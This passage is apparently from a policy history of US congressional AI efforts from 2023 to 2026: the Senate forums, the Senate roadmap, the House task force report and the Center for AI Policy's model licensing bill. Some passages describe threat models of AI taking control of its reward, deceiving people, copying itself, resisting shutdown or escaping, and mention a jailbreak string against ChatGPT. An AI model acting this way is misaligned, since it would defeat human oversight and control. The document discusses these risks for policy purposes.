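The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, lasted two hours. Miller records only two senators besides the hosts attending any part of it, Democrats Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla. Five attended the national security forum the same day. But the room was more crowded than usual with guests and congressional staffers, so the discussion reached some of the people who draft legislation.

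In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside the first hour for risks and the second for solutions. He said the aim was not to cause panic, and he asked the guests to consider what guardrails, "if any", would prevent long-term harm. He also asked them to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power, though several guests had already referred to electricity, uranium or nuclear regulation in their written statements.

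He then gave each of the 17 guests 30 seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual work. "P(doom)" is slang among AI researchers for the probability of a catastrophe, and some guests found it surreal to hear the term in the Senate. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a figure in the double digits. He said afterwards that he did not much care whether the odds were those of a coin flip or of Russian roulette, because either was unacceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question, saying that people were deciding what would happen, not forecasting it like the weather.

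Russell also noticed that some guests put the probability at zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk. Nobody published the answers, so his observation is second-hand evidence. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor who also attended, makes the reverse accusation in his written statement, that nonprofits exaggerate the danger to raise money and large companies do so to burden smaller competitors. Both accusations may be partly true, but neither helps much in judging the arguments.

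Those arguments are easier to follow in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, which lists statements from 15 of the 17 guests.

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) starts from the alignment problem, which is that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably do what its developers intend. He describes three ways a powerful system could end up with harmful goals. Someone might deliberately instruct it to preserve itself above all else. Its developers might try to build in safety constraints that fail, as when researchers found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer dangerous questions. Or the training itself might go wrong, because developers reward good behaviour and penalize bad, and a capable system might learn to value the reward and take control of the process that provides it.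 A system with any of these goals would have reasons to deceive people, copy itself and resist being shut down. Bengio grants that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers nobody has reproduced in a laboratory, but he still considers a catastrophe a distinct possibility and thinks regulators should not wait for proof.

His main proposal is to shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that a potentially catastrophic system is safe before fully training it, much as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The government would register the most powerful models, using the amount of computation used to train them as a rough guide to which ones need attention, and would hold a switch to turn them off. A regulator, rather than a chief executive, would decide whether a company could release a powerful model for anyone to download.

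Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, agrees about the burden of proof but would apply it before release. He admits that "safe" is too vague for a legal test, so he suggests starting with a few things that no system may do, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. A developer would have to prove that its system would not do them, and any system that did would have to come off the market. This approach is practical because legislators can write down a banned behaviour without having to define AGI. Russell acknowledges that passing the test would not show that a system was harmless, and he does not claim that developers yet know how to produce the proofs. He wants the rule partly because it would force them to do the research.

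Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, is the most pessimistic. He writes that AI systems of the time posed no existential threat, but that if anyone builds AI smarter than people before solving the alignment problem, the most likely outcome is human extinction. He wants an international coalition whose members would neither build such systems nor allow anyone else to until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. His requests to Congress are smaller. It could create an office with the power to license frontier AI, set up a registry of advanced chips, spend more on enforcing export controls, and require companies to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute. He notes that President Biden's recent executive order clearly required developers to report test results but was ambiguous about whether they had to run any tests, and requiring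 only the reports would give companies a reason not to test. In a note published on the day of the forum, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he adds that he told the senators they could not reuse the approach of the past fifty years.

The opponents had quite different reasons. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, wants the government to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He writes that an electric motor can power a blender, a car or an armed drone, and that regulators sensibly set rules for cars and weapons rather than for powerful motors. He also thinks that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger, and that a small model can give bad medical advice as easily as a large one. He would put stricter requirements on products that could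 do serious harm, such as medical devices, and on those with very many users.

Ng also estimates the risk of extinction over the next hundred years. He puts the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at below 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to notice and stop it at below 1 in 100, and the chance that it obtains the means to kill everyone at below 1 in 100. Multiplying the three gives a risk below 1 in 10 million. He presents the calculation as an illustration of a method and calls some of his assumptions debatable. All three inputs are guesses. If the chances were 1 in 10, 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, the answer would be 1 in 200, and the method gives no reason to prefer his numbers to these. The steps are also connected, because a system capable of obtaining the means to kill everyone would probably be good at avoiding detection too. Breaking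 the risk into steps does at least show people which step they disagree about, which for Ng and Bengio is mostly the first.

The motor analogy has a similar weakness. It works for misuse, where a person chooses how to use the technology, but Bengio, Russell and Bourgon were mainly worried about systems that act on goals nobody chose, and motors don't do that.

*Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) presents the views of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where Casado is a general partner. He calls "AI doomerism" a danger because predictions made with little or no data could lead to rules that hold back useful work. Most of the statement defends open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He argues that outsiders can find flaws in it, that academics need it, and that licensing would favour the largest companies and help China. Some of this is plausible, and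 Bengio also worries about concentrated power, though he proposes publicly funded nonprofit laboratories as the answer. But Casado also claims, falsely, that the industry had recently "solved" the problem that AI models are black boxes whose reasoning nobody can explain. Russell and Bourgon told the same senators the opposite, and the representative who was still unaware of the problem in 2025 shows how easily such a claim could persist in Congress.

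Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* takes a more moderate position. Omaar, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, compares fears about AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison is loose, because physicists had well-tested theories with which to assess that danger, while she describes AI safety research as nascent. She nevertheless proposes preparing for the risk through an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. The institute would define AGI, develop tests for it and prepare a plan in case someone builds it, and AI companies could take part voluntarily. However, it would raise the alarm only after someone had built the system that Bourgon wants to prevent.

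Some guests thought the debate was badly framed. Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, told the senators that the best way to address theoretical future risks was to address the harm AI was already causing, according to Data & Society's *Written Statement US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Okezue Bell, who leads the technology advocacy group Fidutam, said that many guests shared that view. It appeals to legislators because they can work on one set of problems and hope for progress on both. But the solutions only partly overlap. Enforceable rules on transparency and accountability would help with both, but protecting people from a biased hiring tool does little to stop a frontier model from copying itself.

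In the 15 statements, the two sides agreed on government work to measure the risk, which Congress could easily fund. Bourgon suggested more money for NIST to study dangerous capabilities, and Ng wanted to fund the same agency to work out which fears were realistic. The two sides disagreed about whether a developer should have to prove anything before training or releasing a model.

### The Senate roadmap

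When the forums ended, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. During the next five months, four other senators sent the working group a proposal limited to extreme risks. The group released its roadmap on 15 May 2024. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that Schumer had warned people not to expect one huge bill and said that the committees would turn the roadmap into legislation.

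The roadmap's clearest request is for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, and to reach that level as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal advisory body. The senators also ask the Appropriations Committee to help draft an emergency spending measure to fill the gap. The money would go to research across many agencies, semiconductor work, prizes for solving hard problems, and computing resources for academics. The list also includes AI testing at NIST and the AI Safety Institute, but the roadmap gives no amount for either. An advocate for the institute could quote the passage to appropriators, who would then have to choose the amount.

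The wording on safety is much more cautious. The senators encourage companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards", which are the industry's own. They also encourage committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, as long as the rules protect companies' proprietary information and allow innovation to continue. They mention that some guests had proposed basing the rules on the amount of computation instead, as the executive order did.

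One recommendation comes close to what Bengio and Russell had asked for. Under it, committees would develop an analytical framework specifying the circumstances that would justify requiring evaluation of a model before its release. They would still have to write the requirement, pass it and choose an agency to enforce it.

In most of the document, the senators "encourage the relevant committees" to "consider", "explore", "investigate" or "review", usually without naming the committee. They are more direct where the parties already agreed. They support a strong federal privacy law, call for legislation against AI-generated sexual images of children, and want Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power and data. The deference was partly unavoidable, since committee chairs do not like being told what to write, and four senators from two parties had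 to agree on every line. But advocates who had spent months trying to influence the roadmap now had to start again with each chair, a few months before an election.

The senators' report addresses long-term risk, but in weaker language than the forum used. In the introduction, the senators name "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that brought them together. They want any rules to account for short-, medium- and long-term risks. In the national security chapter, they acknowledge the uncertainty about AGI and ask committees to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and develop a policy on that basis. They also ask for a way to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons information.

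The Senate roadmap's passages on long-term risk are all in the main text, and none is dismissive, although some safety advocates have complained that Congress's reports mention existential risk and alignment only in dismissive footnotes. The complaint is closer to the truth about alignment, because the roadmap never uses the word in its technical sense. The eighth forum was called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" when it met, but the roadmap lists it as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The main text also does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". A staffer who read only the roadmap would learn that AI might become dangerous in the long run, but not that Bengio, Russell and Bourgon thought it might escape human control, or why.

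### Reactions to the roadmap

The Center for AI Policy, which had its own bill to promote, was scathing. In *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere*, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained that the Senate's leaders had not produced any draft legislation after a year of listening sessions, and that their roadmap had "no destination". This is accurate as a description of the text but a little unfair to the senators, who had said all along that the committees would do the drafting.

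*Turning Vision into Action*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was meant to help Congress carry out the roadmap. It praises the senators' "remarkable grasp" of the important questions, then argues that regulation of the riskiest systems is urgent. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had helped write the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the most powerful AI. He had also been a guest at the second forum, and an organization that hoped for more invitations had good reason to be polite. Flattery of this kind is also useful because a vague recommendation leaves room for an outside group to suggest what it should mean, and a staffer can more easily take up a proposal that claims to carry out the majority leader's own plan.

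Zvi Mowshowitz's line-by-line blog review, *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, points out that existential risk was a subject for at most part of the last two forums, while the ordinary benefits and harms of AI each got three full ones. *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap*, from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposes regulation, lists the step away from the "existential risk" narrative first among the report's good points. Because the two had opposite hopes for the report, they are probably right that it plays down existential risk.

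People worried about present harms were at least as unhappy. In *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, argued that the senators had paid too little attention to the harm AI was already doing and therefore had no policies to address it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had found the second forum encouraging, but he compared the roadmap to a student's final paper recycled from old material to get a passing grade, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Patrick Gaspard, another former guest, was gentler. In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans*, he welcomed the agreement between the parties and pressed for the privacy law.

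The praise came mostly from groups that liked the roadmap's spending or bipartisan tone. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* commended its balance between benefits and risks. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) praised the emphasis on research but doubted that the roadmap would have much immediate effect. It also warned that the House had begun its own work and might reach different conclusions. *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the roadmap a wish list and questioned the $32 billion, given how much private companies were already spending.

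### The House task force

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in February 2024 and appointed twelve members each. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, chaired it, with Ted Lieu as co-chair. The task force was six times as large as the Senate's group but had no more power to move a bill. It included members of several of the committees that would have to write one, which might have made its agreements easier to carry out.

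The task force heard from more than 100 experts over several months. It published a 273-page report on 17 December 2024 (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, 2025). The report has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters (Iyer and Hendrix, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, 2024). The chapters cover subjects including federal agencies' use of AI, national security, privacy, civil rights, copyright, open models, energy, healthcare and farming. The members wanted to help the government adopt AI while setting guardrails to protect the public and national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024).

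The members preferred to leave regulation to existing agencies, each in its own field, and wanted Congress to proceed in small steps. They recommended that agencies tell people when AI plays a part in government decisions. They wanted a study of the existing rules before Congress acted on whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is called preemption. They found little evidence so far for restricting open models, and recommended judging the danger of AI-assisted weapons by how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do. On those last points, the task force was closer to Casado than to Bengio. *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said the findings closely matched the Chamber's own call for risk-based rules designed for each sector.

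That approach makes sense for most uses of AI, since the Food and Drug Administration already knows about medical devices and a bank regulator knows about loans. The approach fits frontier models badly, because no sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose system before anyone has put it to a particular use. Bengio and Bourgon wanted the government to examine systems at that stage.

The complaint about footnotes is stronger against the House report. The Center for AI Policy supported several of the recommendations and praised the task force for reaching a consensus, but it found the word "catastrophic" only once in the report, in a footnote. It also said that the report did not discuss AI agents escaping human control and tacitly assumed that AI could never coach terrorists in building weapons of mass destruction. The Center repeated the count in January 2025 in an opinion article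 for *The Hill*, *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety*. A word count is a crude test, since a report can discuss a danger under another name, and by the Center's own account this one did discuss chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Center's more serious criticism is that the report did not discuss loss of control.

The omission is odd because Lieu, who co-chaired the task force, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and later sponsored the 2026 shutdown bill. The most likely explanation is the need for consensus among 24 members of two parties, many of whom had never treated loss of control as a serious possibility. The task force said its report was "not the final word on AI" and that it had not fully explored many significant issues, including international cooperation, supply chains and antitrust, according to Claims Journal (2024).

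### What became law

Both reports came at a bad time. The Senate report left the committees about seven months to act, with an election during that period. The House report came out less than three weeks before the 118th Congress ended, when Republicans were about to control both chambers and the White House. In January 2025, Schumer became minority leader and no longer controlled the Senate's schedule.

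Congress did not enact even the recommendations that had a deadline. Schumer had said in May 2024 that Amy Klobuchar was almost ready to move on rules for AI in elections, and her committee approved three bills on the day the roadmap came out. None became law before the November election. The CREATE AI Act lapsed with other unfinished bills in January 2025, although both reports favoured giving researchers better access to computing resources.

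The clearest success was the Take It Down Act, which the President signed in May 2025 after the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The roadmap had supported considering such legislation, but the forums deserve little credit, because Ted Cruz and Klobuchar promoted the bill separately and victims of such images were sympathetic witnesses whom nobody wanted to oppose.

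The request that committees study AGI had a smaller and less direct result. The defence bill signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI systems, including AGI. The committee deals with the military's own preparations and has no authority over the companies that build the models.

As of September 2026, almost three years after the eighth forum, no federal law required developers to evaluate frontier models before release. The roadmap had also called for Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, advocates focused much of their effort on the narrower goal of a law giving the institute a permanent legal basis.

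## The Center for AI Policy and its model bill

When congressional staffers asked Akash Wasil for a draft bill in 2023, he had none to give them. By spring 2024, the Center for AI Policy had a draft of a federal law for licensing frontier AI, and it published the full text. Until it ran out of money in 2025, the center urged congressional offices to adopt the bill or borrow from it.

### From volunteers to lobbyists

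Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center in June 2023. Green-Lowe, its executive director, describes what followed in a May 2025 appeal for donations. The group hired its first professionals in the winter of 2023–24, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, had come to work on legislation, but before long he was also managing the staff, recruiting, and writing all the funding applications. The Center averaged about six full-time employees and reached ten only in January 2025.

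The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) organization, a type of US nonprofit that may lobby without limit and endorse candidates. A 501(c)(3) charity may lobby only within limits and may not endorse candidates, but its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The Center gave up that advantage so that it could openly ask Congress for particular laws. Green-Lowe wanted "strong" laws, meaning ones that would make developers significantly less likely to build or release extremely dangerous models. He concentrated on Congress because it rarely repeals its own laws, while a new President can cancel an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. He also chose Congress because it can override the states.

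### What the 2024 bill contained

The Center posted the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act online in March 2024 and formally launched it on 9 April. On its web page for the bill, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the Center offered to help offices adapt any part of the text. In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section and quoted its main definitions.

The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The President would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years. The agency would sort AI systems into four levels of concern.

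| Level | Systems covered | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At first, any system with fewer than 10²⁴ operations in its final training run | Nothing |
| Medium | Systems at or above 10²⁴ operations that do not meet the test for a higher level | Register the training plan in advance and test the system every month |
| High | Systems with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
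| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

The threshold of 10²⁴ operations, or single arithmetic steps, was a hundredth of the one in Biden's order, and Mowshowitz thought it was too low. But the threshold determined only whether a developer had to register and test a system. Permits depended on what the system could do, which partly answers Andrew Ng's objection that computation is a poor measure of danger.

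Makers of specialized systems, such as self-driving cars, fraud detectors and weather forecasting models, could use a fast-track form less than two pages long. The agency would also track high-performance AI hardware to know who was accumulating the chips needed for a very large training run.

Under the bill's civil liability rules, developers would owe a duty of care and could be liable for harm even if they had not been negligent, with an exception for honest error. Liability would be joint and several, so an injured person could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. Private plaintiffs and the government could sue, and courts could award punitive damages. Developers could not avoid liability by arguing that their model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment.

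In an emergency, the President could give the agency special powers for up to a year, after which only Congress could extend them. With these powers, the agency could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier development. In a letter to the magazine Reason, Green-Lowe wrote that the powers would lapse after two months without the President's approval, which implies that the agency could act before getting it.

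### One model's path through the permits

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations in a new data centre. If it expects an unremarkable model, it registers a plan that gives the maximum computation, the model's purpose, its expected benchmark scores and the place of training. It then tests the model every month. If the model scores 83% on one of the bill's listed benchmarks in the third month, the company has to stop training and report the result, because a score of 80% on any of them makes the model a high-concern system.

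A company aiming to build frontier AI would need permits from the start. To get the hardware permit, it would have to explain how it would protect the data centre from hackers and thieves and verify its customers' identities. The permit would cover only that hardware, so a substantial expansion would require another application.

For the training permit, the company states the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have, why they would be safe, and how it expects them to develop during training. It also needs a plan for surprises, including a possible full halt and a report to the government, and a plan to prevent the model from escaping. Three randomly selected human officials, called "AI Judges" in the bill, have 60 days to review the application with help from private technical experts. They can reject it, ask for revisions or impose conditions, such as insurance or an outside audit.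 In this case they approve it, provided that auditors test the model before training ends.

The company needs a permit to possess the finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. To get one, it must show how it will prevent theft and limit access. It needs another permit to deploy this version of the model to a particular group of users. The judges consider whether the model is reliably aligned, whether the company can monitor it and shut it down, and whether the model could copy itself, speed up AI research or help someone make a biological weapon. The auditors have found that the model gives useful advice on making a pathogen more contagious, so the judges refuse the deployment permit. The company can appeal to a permanent board, which may reconsider the whole case, and then to the courts. If its managers had knowingly broken the condition about auditors, they could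 have gone to prison for 10 to 25 years.

Without appeals, the reviews could take up to four months if the company applied for two permits together before training and two together afterwards, or eight months if it applied for them one at a time. Any substantial change to the model would require a new application. Much would depend on how quickly the judges approved harmless changes, and the bill's text could not guarantee quick approval.

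A company that wanted to let anyone download its model's weights would find it even harder to get approval, because it could not trace the users, monitor what they did or shut the model down. The bill required the agency to consider the benefits of open release and ruled out automatic refusals, but Mowshowitz calculated that an open model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment. He supports strict rules and thought this was the right result. Still, it would come close to a ban on open release of high-concern models, and the bill would have been clearer if it had said so.

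### Objections to the bill's scope and powers

Libertarian critics attacked the bill at once. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint, in free speech law, is a government ban on expression before it takes place. The objection therefore depends on courts treating AI models as speech, which is far from settled. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, considered the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career.

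Chilson objected to passages that weakened Congress's power to review the agency's rules. Congress normally has 60 days to review a major new rule before it takes effect. Under the bill, the agency could skip the wait if it decided that delay would increase a major security risk, although Congress could still overturn the rule later. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could issue a near copy as long as it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%, such as by raising a $1 million penalty to $1.2 million. Mowshowitz, who defended most of the bill, agreed with Chilson that this provision went too far and wanted it removed.

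In a later article for Reason, Chilson argued that the bill would cover harmless systems such as weather forecasting models and would force open-source projects to track their users. Green-Lowe replied that the bill exempted weather models. According to Mowshowitz, they qualified for the short form, which is a light burden but not quite an exemption. On tracking, Green-Lowe said that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but he did not deny that a developer seeking a deployment permit would need a plan for tracing use. Chilson exaggerated the bill's reach, but its rules did conflict with open-source development.

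The agency's discretion is a more serious problem. The agency would score each application, partly on the applicant's resources and reputation, but the bill specified no passing score. A startup with no record could score lower than a large company with the same safety plan, and an administration could refuse a permit to someone it disliked, with Elon Musk being Mowshowitz's example. The drafters wanted flexibility because detailed requirements written in 2024 might soon be obsolete, and a developer could satisfy them to the letter while ignoring their purpose. But they were asking members of Congress to trust future officials of either party with a lot of power over an industry.

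Other readers worried that the bill would be too weak. Jules Robins, who read it at Mowshowitz's request, liked it but thought it relied heavily on having senior officials who believed in its purpose. He also noted that developers might learn to train frontier models on scattered computers instead of the large clusters the agency would be watching. A political professional Mowshowitz consulted thought the bill was well drafted but would have preferred to give the work to an existing agency, which would already have staff and procedures.

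The bill's breadth also made it harder to move through Congress, because its provisions on licensing, liability, criminal penalties and emergency powers would probably have gone to several House committees. The Center told congressional offices that they could use individual provisions, which was more realistic than advancing the whole bill.

### The 2025 version and the missing sponsor

The Center released the second version of its model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April, by which time Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. Green-Lowe called it more Republican-friendly because it relied less on bureaucracy and more on private auditors. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the bill exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, so it would probably have applied only to a handful of very rich companies.

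Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would need independent auditors to certify that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A small federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would check the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. Green-Lowe argued that this would give outside evaluators more leverage. Companies at the time hired them voluntarily, often gave them only a preliminary version of a model, and could rush their work. If the law required their evaluations, they could insist on proper access. An auditor who wants repeat business may still be lenient, so the bill gave the federal office special powers to hire enough technical experts to recognize a weak audit.

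The new version also narrowed the rules on liability and hardware. Private plaintiffs could sue only as a group that had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and identify their customers, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. The new version kept emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties.

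No member of Congress appears to have sponsored either version. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the second version as a template for interested legislators and as "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing. Kraus's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the Center's closing newsletter, lists the model bill separately from the bills that members had introduced. Green-Lowe's appeal for money mentions no sponsor, which he would be very unlikely to leave out. An online article, *The Dawn of Regulation*, mistakenly presents the 2024 text as a Senate bill by Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Gary Peters.

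### Meetings, panels and happy hours

By May 2025, the Center had held 406 congressional meetings, according to Green-Lowe. Many were half-hour conversations about catastrophic risk, which some staffers had never heard of. The lobbyists also introduced staffers to technical experts, sympathetic companies and worried constituents. Staffers often asked what other groups thought of a proposal, because they did not want their member to support a bill that had no chance of passing. The Center therefore kept in touch with the open-source movement, the music industry and people who worked on AI ethics, even when these groups disagreed with the Center.

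Green-Lowe says that the Center met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. His total of 406 meetings is consistent with this only if very few staffers were responsible for AI policy. It averages about 18 meetings a month, enough for quarterly visits to some 55 offices, or about a tenth of the 535 members, before counting any committees. The pace probably rose as the staff grew, but even if all 406 meetings had taken place in the final year, they would have covered only about 100 offices each quarter. Two lobbyists could not cover all of Congress, but concentrating on a few dozen important offices may well have been sensible, and Green-Lowe reports repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee counsels.

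The Center used other events to meet staffers who would not have answered an email about extinction. It held expert panels on subjects they already cared about, such as AI in education, music and cybersecurity, and steered the discussion to the lack of regulation. A former employee wrote in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* in September 2025 that eight such briefings reached more than 150 staffers, or about 19 at each. The Center also held happy hours where staffers could meet AI researchers, and it brought university students to the Capitol to demonstrate AI risks.

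The Center's press work is easier to verify. Green-Lowe counts 46 appearances in mainstream publications, and Fortune (2025) quoted him on reported cuts at the AI Safety Institute. He also claims that the Center helped shift coverage of AI safety groups from suspicion of their donors to support for their cause. The Fortune article is not enough to show this, and many other people were talking to the same journalists.

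### Smaller bills and friendly candidates

By July 2024, the Center had accepted that Congress would not pass its model bill that year. In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), it acknowledged that the election left little time for legislation and offered three shorter proposals, on cybersecurity standards for the AI industry, plans for AI emergencies, and protection for whistleblowers. It released a similar plan in January 2025, replacing emergency preparedness with safety planning for frontier models.

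The Center also endorsed about a dozen bills by members of Congress. Green-Lowe says three sponsors quoted it in their press releases, while the Center's website lists seven bills whose sponsors published its endorsement. The difference may be because the House Science Committee linked to several of the endorsements. The sponsors included Republicans such as Chuck Grassley and Democrats such as Mark Warner, so the Center was at least acceptable to both parties.

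Green-Lowe was proudest of the Center's endorsement of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a House bill by Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat. Companies sell synthetic DNA by mail, and the fear was that a terrorist could use AI to design a dangerous sequence and order it under a false name. The bill would have provided $5 million to develop standards for checking customers. Green-Lowe says the Center was the only organization listed as a supporter, which he found "pretty insane" for such an uncontroversial measure. He thought that when advocates stayed silent about a risk, Congress concluded that experts did not take it seriously.

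The House Science Committee approved the screening bill by voice vote in September 2024, along with eight other AI bills. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) concedes that the screening standards would be voluntary, but predicts that most laboratories would follow them out of self-interest and to please the agencies that fund them. In November, the Center organized a letter in which twelve groups asked congressional leaders to pass AI bills that had cleared committee. The Center wanted licences for frontier models but had spent much of the year working for voluntary standards. Congress passed neither, and the screening bill lapsed.

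Six days before the 2024 election, the Center endorsed two candidates who had answered its questionnaire: Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, and Caroline Gleich, a Democrat who went on to lose her race for the Senate in Utah. Green-Lowe later wrote that both had pledged to promote AI safety. In the answer that the Center for AI Policy (2024) published, Kean discussed protecting companies from Chinese hackers. The group also praised his support for labels on AI-generated content. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, in language that Green-Lowe thought echoed the questionnaire.

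The Center's best claim to direct influence, and the hardest to verify, is Green-Lowe's statement that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. The edits would have strengthened a safety office, protected its financial independence or given new powers to an agency able to use them, but none of the three bills became law. Green-Lowe describes the members as senior but declines to name them because that would breach Washington etiquette. The former employee who repeats the claim is not an independent witness. The claim is still believable, since staffers often ask outside groups for comments.

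Asked whether all this work had any effect, the former employee answers, "we don't really know".

### Why the Center did not ask for a pause

Many people who shared the Center's fears wanted Congress to stop the development of superintelligence. Green-Lowe agreed that an enforceable worldwide ban would probably do more to prevent extinction than audits would, but he preferred making some progress towards a modest law to making none towards a ban. When his team raised a ban or a pause, staffers usually stared blankly and soon ended the meeting. Staffers who heard about mandatory audits instead invited the team back, introduced it to senior colleagues and asked for its comments on their bills.

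Like Nate Soares, Green-Lowe believed in being blunt about the danger. But he was cautious about the remedy, as ControlAI was in its British statement. His account of the meetings is the only evidence of how staffers reacted, and he does not say how often his team tried the bolder request.

He also saw the model bill as preparation for a pause in AI development. The government had no list of the country's data centres and too few experts to decide which models were advanced. If it ordered a pause, it might need months to find out which developers had to stop. An agency that already tracked chips and employed engineers could act much sooner.

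Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass the bill in any particular year. He thought it would act after either a mass movement, which would take years to build, or a "warning shot", an AI disaster serious enough to change politics but not so serious that normal government collapsed. His precedents were the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, and the huge welfare payments during the COVID pandemic. He argued that legislators at such times choose a plan they already understand, from people they already know. He believed that advocates had wasted one opportunity in spring 2023, because they had neither a bill nor a lobby when Congress was alarmed.

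His examples show that a crisis can make an unlikely law possible, but they are weaker evidence that a group with a bill already drafted will shape that law. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, so existing drafts would have been very useful. Dodd-Frank, however, passed nearly two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed, which left plenty of time to write a new bill. An outside group also has to survive until the crisis and keep meeting new staffers as old ones leave. This is expensive, and donors see few results in the meantime.

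### The loss of funding

In 2024, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after one half-hour video call, so Green-Lowe expanded the staff. In 2025, funding fell by more than half. The Center needed at least $1.6 million a year, most of it for salaries, and by May it had about $150,000, enough to last until the end of the month. It had unsuccessfully asked eight funders for money, including Open Philanthropy, then the largest donor in AI safety, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

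Green-Lowe says none of them gave him a specific criticism. They told him that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that they had heard doubts about the Center from others. In his series of posts *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that the movement spent far too much on research and far too little on advocacy.

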